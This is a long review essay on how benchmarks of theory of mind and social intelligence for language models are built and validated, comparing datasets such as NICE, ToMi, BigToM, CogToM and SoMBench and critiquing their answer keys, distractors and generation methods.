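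In *EmoBench*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2024) object that many emotion datasets reward simple associations, such as loss with sadness. They first asked GPT-4 for example scenarios. These tended to name the emotion outright, so the developers used them only as a source of topics and wrote 400 items by hand. Half are about understanding emotions and half about what to do in an emotional dilemma. Many of the understanding items break a familiar association. In one, a teacher gives F as the highest mark because it stands for "full", and a student who has just received an F feels proud. The models tended to answer that the student was disappointed. Sabour and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's examples may still have biased the items.

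For *SocialEval*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) hired screenwriters, who wrote 153 branching scripts in which the main character's choices lead to different endings. The scripts yielded 2,493 items on 32 abilities. The definitions of the abilities come from the Behavioral, Emotional, and Social Skills Inventory, a self-report inventory which has no correct answers, so the developers had to invent one for every item. Public sources offered few scripts about manipulating or harming others to work from, so there are only ten scripts for each of those themes, compared with 25 to 29 for each of the others.

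### Adapting or starting afresh

The main argument for adapting an existing test is that researchers already know its faults, whereas they would have to discover those of a new one. They have used the hinting task for three decades, for example, and know that many healthy adults get full marks on it. The answer key is also easier to defend when an item follows an established paradigm such as the false-belief task.

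People who prefer to write new items cite coverage, contamination, and the difficulty of making an old item measure exactly one thing. Situational judgement tests, which describe a situation and ask what to do, provide some evidence on the last point. Writers usually base them on real incidents at work, and the scores then tend to reflect one general factor that nobody can interpret. Mielke, Breil and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing distinguishable social skills in medical admission*, started instead from definitions of agency (pursuing goals and taking responsibility) and communion (building good relations with others). They wrote 15 situations for each construct, with responses showing a low, medium or high level of it.

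When 1,527 applicants to a medical school took the test, a statistical model with two factors fitted their answers much better than a model with one, as the developers had intended. Communion scores correlated 0.15 with applicants' descriptions of their own communal personality and 0.12 with their accounts of past communal behaviour, below the 0.20 or so that the developers had expected. Writing the items from definitions gave the test a clearer structure, but there was little evidence that it predicted how people behave.

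Mielke and colleagues also had two experts who had not worked on the test match each situation to one of six constructs. This check would have suited NICE, whose evaluators instead rated how well an item fitted the facet its writers had assigned to it. An item that fits two facets equally well can pass such a rating but is more likely to fail a matching test.

Much of the dispute is about whether an adapted item keeps the validation of the original test. In NICE, adapting an item usually meant writing a new scenario, giving it a Chinese setting and replacing the original answer format with a ranking. An item changed this much keeps a useful idea for a situation but not the original's validation, so it needs as much new evidence as one written from scratch.

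The advantage of new items is also smaller than it looks, as the false-belief results from ToMBench show. Breaking the familiar pattern, as in the example where an F means full marks, probably matters more than new wording, and a writer can do that as easily in an adapted item as in a new one. A mixture like the one in NICE therefore seems reasonable, provided that the developer reports scores for adapted and new items separately, which Qi and colleagues do not do.

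### One hint in three formats

Changing the answer format can alter an item as much as changing its story. Suppose Paul has had friends to dinner and only Grete is still there. At half past eleven he yawns and says to her, "I'm on the early shift tomorrow." What does Paul mean?

In the open format of the original hinting task, the respondent has to notice unprompted that Paul wants something. "He'd like Grete to go home" earns full marks. "He's tired" is true, but the examiner has to decide whether it is enough. Klein and colleagues compared two sets of scoring criteria. Of 286 healthy volunteers, 58 had a perfect score under the looser set and 15 under the stricter one. Among patients, the stricter scores correlated more strongly with a test of everyday living skills (0.38 versus 0.28) but were less stable on retesting (0.60 versus 0.71).

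Strachan and colleagues left out the second, plainer hint when they gave the task to language models, and marked each answer as right or wrong. This made the test stricter, but the scores no longer distinguish a respondent who needs a second hint from one who never understands.

The main drawback of open answers is the cost of marking them, which language models have greatly reduced. In *Large language models for autism*, Poglitsch, Reiss and colleagues (2025) wrote new stories about hints, irony, lies and faux pas, each with a counterpart that lacked the feature. In one counterpart, a man with a headache simply says he will take a painkiller. GPT-4o marked the answers of 21 people for 24 US cents, and its scores did not differ significantly from those of four experts. But the statistical test compared the overall spread of scores, which can match even when two markers disagree about which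 answers were right. Most answers were also correct, so there were few mistakes to catch. A developer who wants to use a model as a marker should compare its marks with those given by people, answer by answer.

As a multiple-choice item, the story might have these options:

- Paul wants Grete to go home.
- Paul wants Grete to wake him in the morning.
- Paul is unhappy with his working hours.
- Paul wants Grete to help with the washing-up.

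With four options, anyone can score the item instantly, but a respondent who guesses will be right one time in four. Three of the options also suggest that Paul wants something from Grete, so a respondent who would have taken his remark as small talk has reason to reconsider. If the story mentioned a pile of dirty plates, the last option would become defensible. An examiner could accept that answer in an open format, but in multiple choice the writer has to remove either the plates or that option.

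*Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticises ToMBench because a chosen option does not show whether the model understood the question. *OmniToM* (2026) gives examples from a test in which models separately recorded what each character in ToMBench stories believes. In some cases, a model answered every question about a story correctly but made errors in its record of the characters' beliefs. Because the models produced the record and the answers separately, these cases don't show how the models arrived at their answers.

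Psychologists have also converted a free-response test to multiple choice. In the Frith–Happé animations, triangles move as if chasing or tricking each other, and people describe what they see. Scoring the descriptions is slow and subjective, so researchers produced a multiple-choice version in 2011. Livingston, Shah and colleagues note in *Further developing the Frith–Happé animations* that few others had used it and that it was unclear whether the original findings would replicate.

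A ranking item requires a different question, because the four interpretations of Paul's remark have no natural order. One is right, and none of the others is nearly right. The writer could ask instead what Grete should say, and have the respondent rank these replies:

- "Is that the time? Thank you for dinner, I'll get my coat."
- "I'll be off as soon as I've finished this glass."
- "You poor thing! Let me make some tea and you can tell me about it."

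The correct ranking is the order shown. Three replies can be arranged in six ways, so random guessing is right one time in six. Someone who spots the best reply and guesses the rest will be right half the time. The offer of tea sounds kind but ignores the hint, so a respondent who judges by warmth alone will rank it too high. A multiple-choice item that asked only for the best reply would miss that mistake.

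But the item now also measures manners. Someone could understand Paul perfectly and still think it ruder to finish the wine than to offer tea. NICE gives credit only for the exact order, so that person gets zero, the same as someone who put the tea first. For *Situational judgment test validity*, researchers interviewed people about how they ranked responses. Some people settled the two extremes first and then filled in the middle, and some admitted to guessing. With three options, choosing the extremes determines the middle one, so the ranking depends a good deal on whether the worst option is clearly the worst.

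Chance scores also depend on how a developer combines questions. EmoBench counts an item on understanding emotions as correct only if the model picks both the right emotion and the right cause. Random answers score 2.6% on these items and about 24% on the dilemmas, which have one question each. In English, GPT-4 scored 59.75% on the understanding items and 75.5% on the dilemmas, so the raw percentages exaggerate how much worse it was at understanding emotions.

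### What the NICE results rest on

Qi and colleagues tested five leading models in April 2026 and compared them with 14 adults. The models gave the keyed ranking 75.1% of the time, and the adults 70.4%. Both figures are far above chance, which is about 17%, so the keys are not arbitrary. Still, educated native speakers disagreed with the experts on almost three rankings in ten. If most of them preferred the same alternative order on an item, its key is doubtful. If their answers were scattered, the item may be unclear or hard. The average doesn't show which of these happened, but a count of how many people chose each order would.

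The table shows six of the 11 dimensions. The accuracy figures are averages for the 14 people and the five models.

| Dimension | New items | Validity rating | Reliability rating | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observational imitation | 9 of 12 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 60.7% | 63.9% |
| Adaptive learning | 9 of 12 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 68.5% | 78.9% |
| Sociocultural intelligence | 9 of 12 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 71.4% | 67.2% |
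| Communication | 5 of 12 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 51.8% | 42.8% |
| Self-consistency | 2 of 12 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 58.3% | 72.2% |
| Emotional utilisation | 0 of 12 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 82.7% | 95.6% |

Observational imitation and adaptive learning consist mostly of new items and have the lowest validity ratings in the benchmark. The abilities themselves may be the reason, since sociocultural intelligence has just as many new items and is rated slightly higher than emotional utilisation, which has none. Observational imitation means learning how people behave by watching them, which is hard to test with a short text and three replies. The evaluators found these items clear and neutral, and mainly doubted whether they measured the intended ability. The writers had to start from scratch, possibly because there was also a lack of suitable existing tests. The 12 items on imitation share only five scenarios, so a weakness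 in one scenario could affect several items.

Experts rated self-consistency highest for validity, but people gave the keyed order only 58.3% of the time. Expert approval evidently does not guarantee that other people will agree with the answer.

The paper's main finding is that models are weak at communication, the only dimension in which people did clearly better. Communication also has the lowest reliability rating, and people agreed least with the key on it. Its 12 items cover six facets. The largest gap, 52 percentage points, is in conversations with several turns. But Claude Opus 4.7 got every item in that facet right and Qwen3.6-plus got none, which looks more like a difference between models than a shared weakness. Qi and colleagues treat the gaps in two other facets as exploratory because there are so few items.

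The statistics make the comparison look more reliable than it is. One table gives the number of models as 15, but these are the five models run three times each. The developers set the models to choose their most likely output every time, so repeated runs add little information. This also makes it unsurprising that a model usually got a communication item right in all three runs or wrong in all three. A model would repeat its answer even if the answer key were wrong, so this consistency does not by itself show the systematic weakness that Qi and colleagues infer from it.

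The paper reports no check for memorised material, although most of the items are adapted from published sources. If memorisation helped, models should have a larger lead over people on adapted items than on new ones. The published figures allow only a rough comparison. The models' average lead is about 3 percentage points in the three dimensions with mostly new items and about 6 in the other eight. This gap is consistent with memorisation, but the dimensions differ in so many other ways that it could easily have another cause.

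### The 180-degree bow and who sets the key

One item in NICE describes a first meeting. All the models and all 14 people chose the same best response, but they disagreed about a response in which someone bows at 180 degrees. That response is last in the answer key. Ten people also ranked it last, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked it second every time. When the researchers asked for explanations, one participant described the bow as implausible in real life, and GPT-5.5 took it as a sign of politeness. Qi and colleagues conclude that models may overvalue open displays of deference.

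The item may instead measure how literally someone reads a number. A person who bowed at 180 degrees would be bent double with their head by their shins. A reader who pictures this will find it absurd, while one who takes the number as an exaggeration for a very deep bow will find it only excessive. The four remaining people also gave the same order as GPT-5.5, and we wouldn't conclude that they don't understand body language.

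The bow item is probably the only one of the 137 items that tests nonverbal communication, so it matters more than a single item normally would. The paper reports that models trail people by 24.8 percentage points in this area. The results on the bow item give the same gap, with 10 of 14 people (71.4%) against 7 of 15 model runs (46.7%), and the results for the individual models also match.

Experts set the scoring key in NICE. *Measuring Teachers’ Social-Emotional Competence* instead derives its key from theories of emotion regulation and of teacher–student interaction, so that a reader can see why a response counts as effective. *Situational Judgment Tests as a method for measuring personality* scores one test in two ways, by comparing answers with the ratings of four experts and by counting how many respondents chose each option.

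An answer key can also give partial credit when experts disagree. In the medical test described in *Impact of panelists’ experience on script concordance test scores of medical students*, the answer that most experts chose earns one point, and any other answer earns a fraction of a point in proportion to the number of experts who chose it. If 17 experts choose one answer and three choose another, the second earns 3/17, or 0.18 points. Under this rule, with the 14 participants as the panel, GPT-5.5's ranking of the bow would earn 4/10, or 0.4, instead of zero. But if the majority is right and the minority has misread the item, partial credit rewards the misreading.

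Experts may not agree with each other either. Beesley, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *Situational judgement tests*, gave 49 senior doctors ten practice questions from a British test for new doctors, each with five responses to rank. The doctors' most common order matched the official key on only four. Exact agreement is a demanding standard, since five responses can be ordered in 120 ways, and four of the six mismatches differed only by a swap of two neighbouring responses. But on one question, their most common order put the officially worst response first and the officially best last.

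In one EmoBench dilemma, a friend jokes that Peter is the reason their group keeps losing at video games. The developers favour a light-hearted reply, while models tended to choose an apology and a promise to improve. Four annotators set the answer keys by dividing points among the options. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was high at 0.85, but two of them had worked on the item beforehand. When two options were judged equally good, the developers rewrote one to make it impractical in the situation. They also kept only situations that all the annotators had experienced. This made the keys more dependable but narrowed the range of social experiences the test covers.

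Answer keys seem to be more reliable for questions about what a character thinks. For *Jev-ToM* (2026), three of its authors answered 249 questions sampled from theory-of-mind benchmarks. At least two of them gave the same answer to 219 questions, and that answer always matched the key. A story can establish what someone believes by stating what they saw, but the right reply to a joke or the proper depth of a bow depends on whose customs the writer has in mind.

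## Items produced from earlier datasets, templates and language models

Two researchers wrote the 137 items in NICE by hand. Developers who want thousands of items usually start from existing material, such as an older dataset, a sentence pattern with blanks, or a language model that imitates examples. These methods take much less work per item, but a mistake in that material can end up in every item made from it.

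### The false-belief task as a template

*Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues, 2018) turned the false-belief task into a grammar, a set of rules from which a program can produce stories. The paper built on a smaller dataset that Grant and colleagues made in 2017. The grammar lists people, objects and actions and specifies which can go together, so that Sally can move an apple but not the reverse.

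The program produces three kinds of story. In the true-belief version, Anne and Sally are in a kitchen with milk in the fridge, and Anne moves the milk to the pantry while Sally is there. In the false-belief version, Sally leaves before Anne moves it. In the second-order version, Anne then leaves as well and Sally comes back, so Sally finds out where the milk is without Anne knowing. The answer keys follow from the pattern:

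| Question | True belief | False belief | Second-order false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was the milk at the beginning? | Fridge | Fridge | Fridge |
| Where is the milk really? | Pantry | Pantry | Pantry |
| Where will Sally look for it? | Pantry | Fridge | Pantry |
| Where does Anne think Sally will look? | Pantry | Fridge | Fridge |

This arrangement of answers affected the results. A memory network, an early kind of question-answering program, often failed the question about where Sally will look but did well on the one about what Anne thinks, although people find the second harder. This is probably because the rule "fridge if Sally ever leaves" works for every story in the table's last row but not in the row above, where Sally may have come back. When Nematzadeh and colleagues changed the answer keys so that both rows followed the same pattern, the program got nearly everything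 right, which showed that its errors had come more from the layout of the answers than from difficulty in reasoning about beliefs.

The answer keys also depend on all containers being transparent, a convention that appears nowhere in the stories. Sally therefore sees the milk in the pantry as soon as she comes back. A program trained on 10,000 examples can learn this convention, but someone who reads a single story can't, and could reasonably answer that Sally will look in the fridge.

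### ToMi and its corrections

Le, Boureau and Nickel released a successor called ToMi in 2019. According to *How FaR Are Large Language Models From Agents with Theory-of-Mind?* (2023), they wanted to remove statistical regularities that had made the earlier stories solvable without theory of mind. According to *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023), ToMi differs from its predecessor by using the same random procedure to generate every type of story and by scattering irrelevant actions and remarks among the relevant ones.

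ToMi still builds all its stories from six kinds of sentence, and its developers assumed that the choice of nouns would not affect the answers. Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in a small study with people in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*. In one story, Oliver and Ethan are in the front yard, and an object is in a basket. Ethan goes to the kitchen, and Oliver then moves the object to another container. The question is where Ethan thinks the object is.

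ToMi's keyed answer is always the basket. When the object was a hat and the other container was a box, 80% of people gave that answer, but only 20% did when Oliver moved an apple to the pantry. Pantries are usually in or near kitchens, so most readers presumably imagined Oliver walking into the kitchen and putting the apple away in front of Ethan. To reach the keyed answer, a reader has to know that characters in ToMi never change rooms unless the story describes the move.

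Several groups repaired parts of ToMi. Arodi and Cheung observed in 2021 that only some stories have a later sentence that reveals where a container is. Sap and colleagues found errors in 2022 and filtered the dataset to produce a cleaner version. Sclar and colleagues added a sentence stating the location of each container and corrected mislabelled second-order questions. As a result, two papers that report "accuracy on ToMi" may have used different items and answer keys.

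These repairs matter beyond ToMi because few alternatives existed. As late as November 2023, *Think Twice* identified only two datasets that tested false beliefs through reading comprehension, ToMi and BigToM. *How FaR Are Large Language Models From Agents with Theory-of-Mind?* used a program to convert ToMi stories into a new dataset, T4D. The program picked out the characters' names, added a sentence and produced new answer options. The researchers used the version of ToMi that Sap and colleagues had cleaned, but the program would also have converted the faulty stories.

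*Perceptions to Beliefs* (2024) took 600 story-question pairs from ToMi and labelled who had witnessed each event. The labels, which are part of the answer key, came from SymbolicToM, a tool that Sclar and colleagues had built to help models answer ToMi questions. A manual check of 50 samples revealed two types of error, which the researchers corrected throughout the dataset.

Hi-ToM (2023) extends the same family with questions about third-order and higher beliefs, such as what Anne thinks Sally thinks Tom believes. OpenToM (2024) keeps the false-belief form but adds questions about emotions. Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) argue in *CogToM* that Hi-ToM and several similar projects stayed essentially within the false-belief framework. Adding levels of belief makes an item harder without making the test cover more of theory of mind.

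Datasets outside this family also inherit errors from earlier ones. *Reasoning for Social Audio-Visual Question Answering* (2026) examines IntentBench, which reuses questions about videos from an older dataset called Social-IQ. Almost 6% of the reused questions were broken. Some had two nearly identical options, and the answers marked as correct included "this is a test" and "I do not speak Spanish". These errors are easy to notice, so probably nobody read the items.

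Small edits to an old item can also produce new faults. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) gives an example from SQuAD2.0, a general reading test with some intentionally unanswerable questions. To write one, a worker changed "is" to "isn't" in an existing question, producing "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?"

### Social IQa: crowd workers expand a knowledge base

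*SocialIQA* (2019) based the items in its Social IQa benchmark on ATOMIC, a large collection of short everyday events with notes on their likely causes and effects, such as what a person wanted, what they needed to do first and how others feel afterwards. Crowd workers first turned an event into a sentence about named people. Other workers then expanded the sentence into a short scene and answered a question based on one type of note.

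In an invented example, the event "PersonX cooks dinner for PersonY" might become "Hugo cooked dinner for Petra because she'd had a hard week." The question "What will Hugo want to do next?" comes from the type of note that records what people want afterwards. A worker might answer "Ask Petra about her week", which becomes the key.

The developers also collected four wrong answers for each question and kept two. Workers wrote some of them by hand, matching the correct answer in topic, length and style. But people who write wrong answers on purpose tend to leave traces, such as more negative wording, which a model can learn to spot. The developers therefore took others from the answers to a different question about the same scene. For example, the answer to "What did Hugo need to do before this?" might be "Buy the ingredients". This is a wrong answer to what Hugo will do next, but it fits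 the scene and nobody wrote it to be wrong. Wrong answers taken from other questions differed much less in style from the correct ones than the handwritten ones did.

*Reasoning for Social Audio-Visual Question Answering* reports a similar effect. It replaced options in 1,264 of the Social-IQ questions with correct answers to other questions. Two models that process video and sound did worse on the changed questions, while the change made little difference to text-only models. The paper suggests that the new options were harder to reject because they were true of the video.

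An option that fits the scene may also be a defensible answer. *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (2024) reports a study in which people rated each answer to Social IQa questions separately, from impossible to very likely. In one scene, Casey paid for priority shipping, but the package had still not arrived after two weeks. Some people would wait for the order and others would complain, and the scene doesn't indicate which Casey would do. For some questions, the answer people rated most plausible was not the one marked correct.

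### Language models fill in the blanks

A language model can write test items in place of crowd workers. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023) introduces BigToM, which uses a causal template. In the template, what a character perceives determines what she believes, and her belief and goal together determine what she does. The table shows a BigToM story, about a woman looking for pearls, next to an invented story.

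| Part of the template | Mei | Karim (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Find a pearl | Photograph an owl |
| First belief | The oyster she spotted contains a pearl | The owl is in the barn |
| Change | The oyster no longer contains a pearl | The owl flies to the church tower |
| Belief if the character notices | The oyster is empty | The owl is in the tower |
| Belief if the character does not notice | The oyster contains a pearl | The owl is in the barn |
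| Questions | What does Mei believe? What will she do? | What does Karim believe? What will he do? |

Karim will take his camera to the barn if he doesn't notice that the owl has left, and to the tower if he does. The template therefore yields matched variants automatically. The topics vary far more than ToMi's baskets and boxes, but the causal structure is always the same.

To check quality, the developers had 200 people rate a sample of BigToM items alongside items from Social IQa and items written by experts. The BigToM items received the highest average rating on every question the raters answered. This is good evidence that people find the stories sensible, but weaker evidence that the items measure the intended construct, because raters can approve a well-written item that a model solves by a shortcut.

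*SimpleToM* (2024) checked its stories more strictly. Two models wrote 3,600 stories in which a character is unaware of an important fact. In one, Emily puts a jar of peanut butter in her trolley without knowing that the manufacturer has recalled it. For each story, three annotators judged whether the character would really be unaware of the fact, and whether the keyed action (here, paying for the jar) made sense only for someone unaware of it. *SimpleToM* kept the 1,147 stories, just under a third, in which all three annotators approved every part.

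ExploreToM uses a program to search for stories that language models get wrong. Aoshima and Akiyama (2025), in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, describe it as a rule-based search that tracks what each character knows. With this record, the program can work out the correct answer however complicated the story becomes. The method partly protects against contamination because the search steers away from stories whose questions a model already answers correctly.

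Aoshima and Akiyama reused items from both projects in their own test, which changed the meaning of some of the items. They present the story of Emily's peanut butter as a Sally–Anne task, although nobody in it moves anything. Their true-belief task consists of ExploreToM questions that they say are unrelated to theory of mind. One of these questions is which room a stethoscope was in at the beginning, and the choices are "hospital supply closet" and "cardboard box". The second is not a room, but it is an option because the researchers took wrong answers from words in the story. They also left out ExploreToM's second-order questions because they doubted the quality of the data.

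### CogToM: 46 tasks expanded by GPT-5.1

CogToM, released in January 2026, uses a language model on a larger scale. Tong and colleagues collected procedures from the psychological literature and rewrote them as short scenes with four-option questions. Some tasks are familiar, such as the strange stories and the hinting task, and others are original. In one original task, someone plays a rain stick, a tube that sounds like rain, in front of a blind person and a deaf person. The blind person will probably think that it is raining, and the deaf person will probably think that they are watching a performance with a stick. The benchmark has 46 tasks covering 36 abilities based on the ATOMS map.

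For each task, the team wrote a specification and five to ten examples. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then produced 75 to 150 new sets of questions and answers in Chinese. Two team members checked that the output suited the task and was varied enough. Two of 42 trained graduate students then answered each question independently and flagged any that seemed poor. Another team member reviewed the flagged questions and those where a student's answer differed from GPT-5.1's, and revised or discarded the faulty ones. This left 8,513 questions, which the team also translated into English. In all, 49 people took part in the checking.

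The team recorded how the students judged GPT-5.1's work before the final revisions. The table shows the figures for six of the tasks as percentages of questions.

| Task | Students agreed with each other | Both agreed with GPT-5.1 | Defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving someone the food they like | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| False belief about a location | 96.3 | 94.6 | 7.2 |
| Choosing how to persuade someone | 100 | 83.0 | 17.0 |
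| Two people's feelings about one event | 79.7 | 78.8 | 8.5 |
| Actions based on a misunderstanding | 73.3 | 71.4 | 23.8 |
| What someone can tell from a single sense | 70.6 | 64.5 | 27.6 |

GPT-5.1 was reliable on tasks that follow a fixed pattern. On persuasion, its stories were clear enough that the students always agreed on the answers, but the model's own answers were wrong for about one question in six. A developer who used those answers without checking them would have published the errors.

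Some of the ambiguity came from the examples that the team wrote, because a model that imitates them will reproduce their weaknesses. The prompt for the task about two people's feelings includes a story in which a woman's boyfriend invites her best friend to a romantic film. The keyed answer is that the woman will be angry, but "sad" is also an option, and plenty of people would choose it. In an example for the last task in the table, a blindfolded man smells a dish of fried ginger with sugar. According to the key, he will most likely think the dish is ginger cola, but cola is a drink, and "stir-fried ginger with sugar" is one of the other options.

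The later checks caught many of these problems but had limits. The students' training included worked examples that explained the answers, so their agreement partly reflects how well they had learned the team's rules. The published procedure also does not include a second blind round, in which new people would answer the revised questions.

GPT-5.1 could not produce complete items for two tasks. In one, a character must estimate a quantity from incomplete information, such as how many sweets in a box are gummies after seeing half of them. GPT-5.1 could write the stories but not choose suitable numbers, so a team member set them by hand. The other task is about how a table looks from different sides. GPT-5.1 could not produce any usable versions, so the team took five examples and used a script to swap the nouns.

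### A model that sits its own test

GPT-5.1 was also one of the 22 models that Tong and colleagues tested. A model might do unusually well on stories it wrote, because their wording and logic suit it. But the checking could also have lowered GPT-5.1's score, because each question the team kept with a corrected answer was one that the model had already got wrong once. Discarding such a question could have raised the score by removing one of the model's mistakes. Tong and colleagues do not report how many questions they revised and how many they discarded, so the direction of the overall effect is unclear.

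The results give no sign that GPT-5.1 gained a large advantage from helping to write the items. It averaged just over 80%, and Qwen3-235B, which had no part in the writing, did about as well or slightly better. But GPT-5.1 might have scored lower on items written by others, so the ranking alone can't show whether it had an advantage. The team could have tested this by having two models write half the items each and comparing each model's scores on the two halves.

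### Perception scores below the level of guessing

The lowest scores in CogToM are on perception, where the median accuracy is about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A preference for one letter can't explain the difference, because the researchers asked each question five times with the options in different orders, so a model that always answered A would still get about 25%. Either the models tend to choose particular wrong answers, or the answer keys are wrong.

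In the published example of the table task, you see a pencil and a computer mouse in the near row, with a water bottle and an apple behind them. Three people stand at the left, right and opposite sides of the table, and the questions are about what each of them sees. All three answer keys are correct. For example, the person on the left has the water bottle and the pencil in the near row, with the apple and the mouse behind.

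The distractors look like a better explanation. The four options are the views from the four sides of the table, so every wrong option is what somebody sees. A model that reports your view instead of the other person's will get every question wrong. One that confuses left and right will be correct only about the person opposite, which is one question in three. A mix of these errors could easily bring the average below 25%. Both errors are real failures of perspective-taking, and the distractors detect them well.

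But the evidence from this task is weaker than the number of questions suggests. All 300 come from five layouts, only one of which appears in the paper, and one wrong answer key in a layout would affect about 20 questions. The items also did not go through the stage in which students answered the questions. The paper nevertheless cites 100% human agreement on the perception tasks, although its statistics give no figure for the table task and 93.6% for the die task. In the die task, the respondent has to work out which picture is on the far side of a die from the rule that opposite faces add up to seven, which requires arithmetic as well as perspective-taking.

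The test conditions probably lowered the scores too, because models were told to output only a letter and show no reasoning. Someone who has to picture a table from another side might sketch it first, and a model can do something similar by writing out its steps. Tong and colleagues conclude that models do well at advanced social reasoning but fail at basic perception, but this conclusion needs to be checked against the scores of models that were allowed to write out their reasoning.

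### Familiar and unfamiliar paradigms

Tong and colleagues also compare tasks from earlier benchmarks with 18 that they call new. Average accuracy per question clusters between 90% and 100% on the older tasks but varies much more on the new ones, where it falls below 60% for many questions. They conclude that the older tasks are close to saturation and that the new ones expose real weaknesses.

"New" here means new to language-model benchmarks. The food task comes from a 1997 study of toddlers, and the double-bluff story comes from Happé (1994). The models' training data may well include descriptions of both, but it probably contains far fewer worked examples of them than of the Sally-Anne task, so familiarity could explain part of the gap.

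Faulty items could explain another part, since the two tasks with the highest defect rates in the table above are both new. On questions like the one about the ginger, models may score low because the answer key is poor. But faulty items can't be the whole explanation, because students agreed on every question in the food task and models averaged only about 60% on it. In the published example from that task, you love biscuits, Ayaka enjoys only the broccoli, and the question is what you should hand her.

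Results on the food task suggest a third explanation, the choice of models. The averages include systems from 2023, such as Llama-2-7B, which scored below 20% on this task. Stronger models did much better, so the task's difficulty for the average model partly reflects the inclusion of old models. Several new tasks also involve more steps. One requires the respondent to track which of several people were present and awake when someone revealed where a treasure was. GPT-5.1 scored 62% on that task and 96% on hidden emotions. The ban on written reasoning would lower scores most on tasks like the treasure one.

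These explanations need different evidence. If practice explains the gap, new stories built on an old paradigm should remain easy, and unfamiliar paradigms should stay hard even when people agree on every answer. If the number of steps explains it, the gap should shrink when models can reason in writing. Comparing only the questions on which people agreed would remove most of the effect of faulty answer keys.

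Tasks with the same name can also differ in content. ToMBench and CogToM both include an "unexpected outcome" task. In ToMBench it concerns surprising emotions, but Tong and colleagues rebuilt it for CogToM around beliefs about a moved object, so the two scores measure different abilities.

### SoMBench: a specification before the story

*ZenGen* (2026), a report from July 2026, describes SoMBench, a benchmark whose developers tried to prevent this kind of drift. They divided social intelligence into 71 paradigms and wrote a four-part specification for each before generating any items. Two of them look roughly like this:

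| Part | Implied meaning | Second-order belief |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Understanding what a speaker means beyond the literal words | Representing what one person thinks another thinks |
| Required evidence | A remark that breaks a rule of ordinary conversation | Nested beliefs that predict what someone will do |
| Distractor | The literal meaning | An answer about whether the belief is true |
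| Expected failure | Taking the remark literally | Dropping a level of belief |

The last row is unusual because the developer predicts the mistake and can then check whether models make it. If models fail an item on implied meaning without choosing the literal answer, the item may be measuring something else.

A model then generated scenarios, each with several types of question: choosing one answer, choosing all the correct answers, judging a statement, and answering freely. After reviewers checked these seed items, the developers made harder versions by writing a new question for the same scenario, or by keeping the questions and changing the scenario so that one question had a different correct answer.

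Paul's remark about his early shift, from the previous section, illustrates the second method. Suppose Grete is spending the night on his sofa and has just mentioned that she always gets up at five. "I'm on the early shift tomorrow" could now be a request to wake him, which was one of the wrong options in the original item. A model that has learned to treat a yawning host as a hint to leave will get this version wrong. But the new answer key is less certain than the old one, because Paul might just want to go to bed.

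The developers produced 15 to 20 changed scenarios for each seed and tested several models on them. They gave high scores to versions in which the models failed the altered question but answered the other questions correctly. They then randomly selected four versions per seed, with higher-scoring versions more likely to be chosen. For rewritten questions, they chose those that produced the most errors while still meeting the specification.

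Fifteen students with a background in psychology then reviewed the 3,484 candidate items. Two students examined each item and answered it before seeing the answer key, and a third settled disagreements. They approved 3,034 items unchanged. The developers repaired 447 and discarded three, leaving 3,481. Scores for the 20 models ranged from 42.69% for Qwen3-8B to 72.08% for Claude Opus 4.8.

### What selection by failure selects

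Models fail an item because it is hard, because it has two defensible answers, or because its answer key is wrong. A developer who keeps the items that models fail will therefore collect both hard items and these two kinds of faulty ones. Suppose 90 of 100 candidate items are sound and 10 are faulty, and models miss 20% of the sound items and 70% of the faulty ones. The developer keeps 18 sound items and 7 faulty ones, so the share of faulty items rises from 10% to 28%. Reviewers would have to remove five of the seven faulty items to bring the share back to 10%.

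The SoMBench developers reduced this risk in two ways. They required models to still answer a scenario's other questions correctly, which should exclude many muddled scenarios, since these would probably cause errors on several questions. They also had reviewers answer before seeing the key, which is a better check than asking whether a keyed answer looks right. About 13% of the items still did not pass unchanged. This figure combines seed items with harder versions, so it doesn't show whether selecting items that models failed brought in more faults. The two groups would be easy to compare, since the developers recorded the origin of every item.

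The published evaluation also includes no human score, so a reader can't tell how much of the missing 28 points comes from difficult items that people answer correctly and how much from items whose answers people disagree about. Selection is also unfair to the models that the developers used as filters, because it removes items that those models get right.

The answer format also accounts for some of the difficulty. On average, models correctly answered 94.47% of the questions with one correct option but only 55.60% of those where they had to choose every correct option. A model gets no credit for a partly correct set. If there are four options and a model judges each one correctly 86% of the time, it will get the whole set right about 55% of the time (0.86⁴ ≈ 0.55). A model with fairly good social judgement can therefore get a low score because the marking is strict.

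*ZenGen* gives averages for each question format that, weighted by the number of questions, imply an overall average of about 69%, but its averages for first-person and third-person stories, 57.76% and 59.82%, imply about 59%. The published scores of individual models fit the lower figure. The claim that none of the 17 main abilities reaches 90% is probably safe, but the averages are not reliable enough for finer comparisons between formats.

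### Scenarios without a key

*Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has no answer keys, which avoids the problem of doubtful ones. It describes social situations along six dimensions, including the number of people, the type of relationship, whether interests conflict and how formal the setting is. A program picks one value for each dimension at random, and a language model turns the combination into a scene. In one example, two former colleagues meet for coffee when one has just raised money for a company and the other's department is being cut.

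Two models each write what one of the characters thinks and says next, and at least three people decide which reply is better. If all three disagree, the researchers discard the comparison. This method suits questions with many good answers, such as how to talk about your success with a friend who is having a hard time. The quality of the scenes also matters less, because an odd detail affects both models equally.

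The resulting ranking shows only which replies people prefer, not whether any of them would be good enough for a real friend. Wang and colleagues spent $132,400 recruiting and training annotators and collected 17,676 votes, or about $7.50 per vote, and every new model requires more votes.

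## Experiments that compare original, new and altered items

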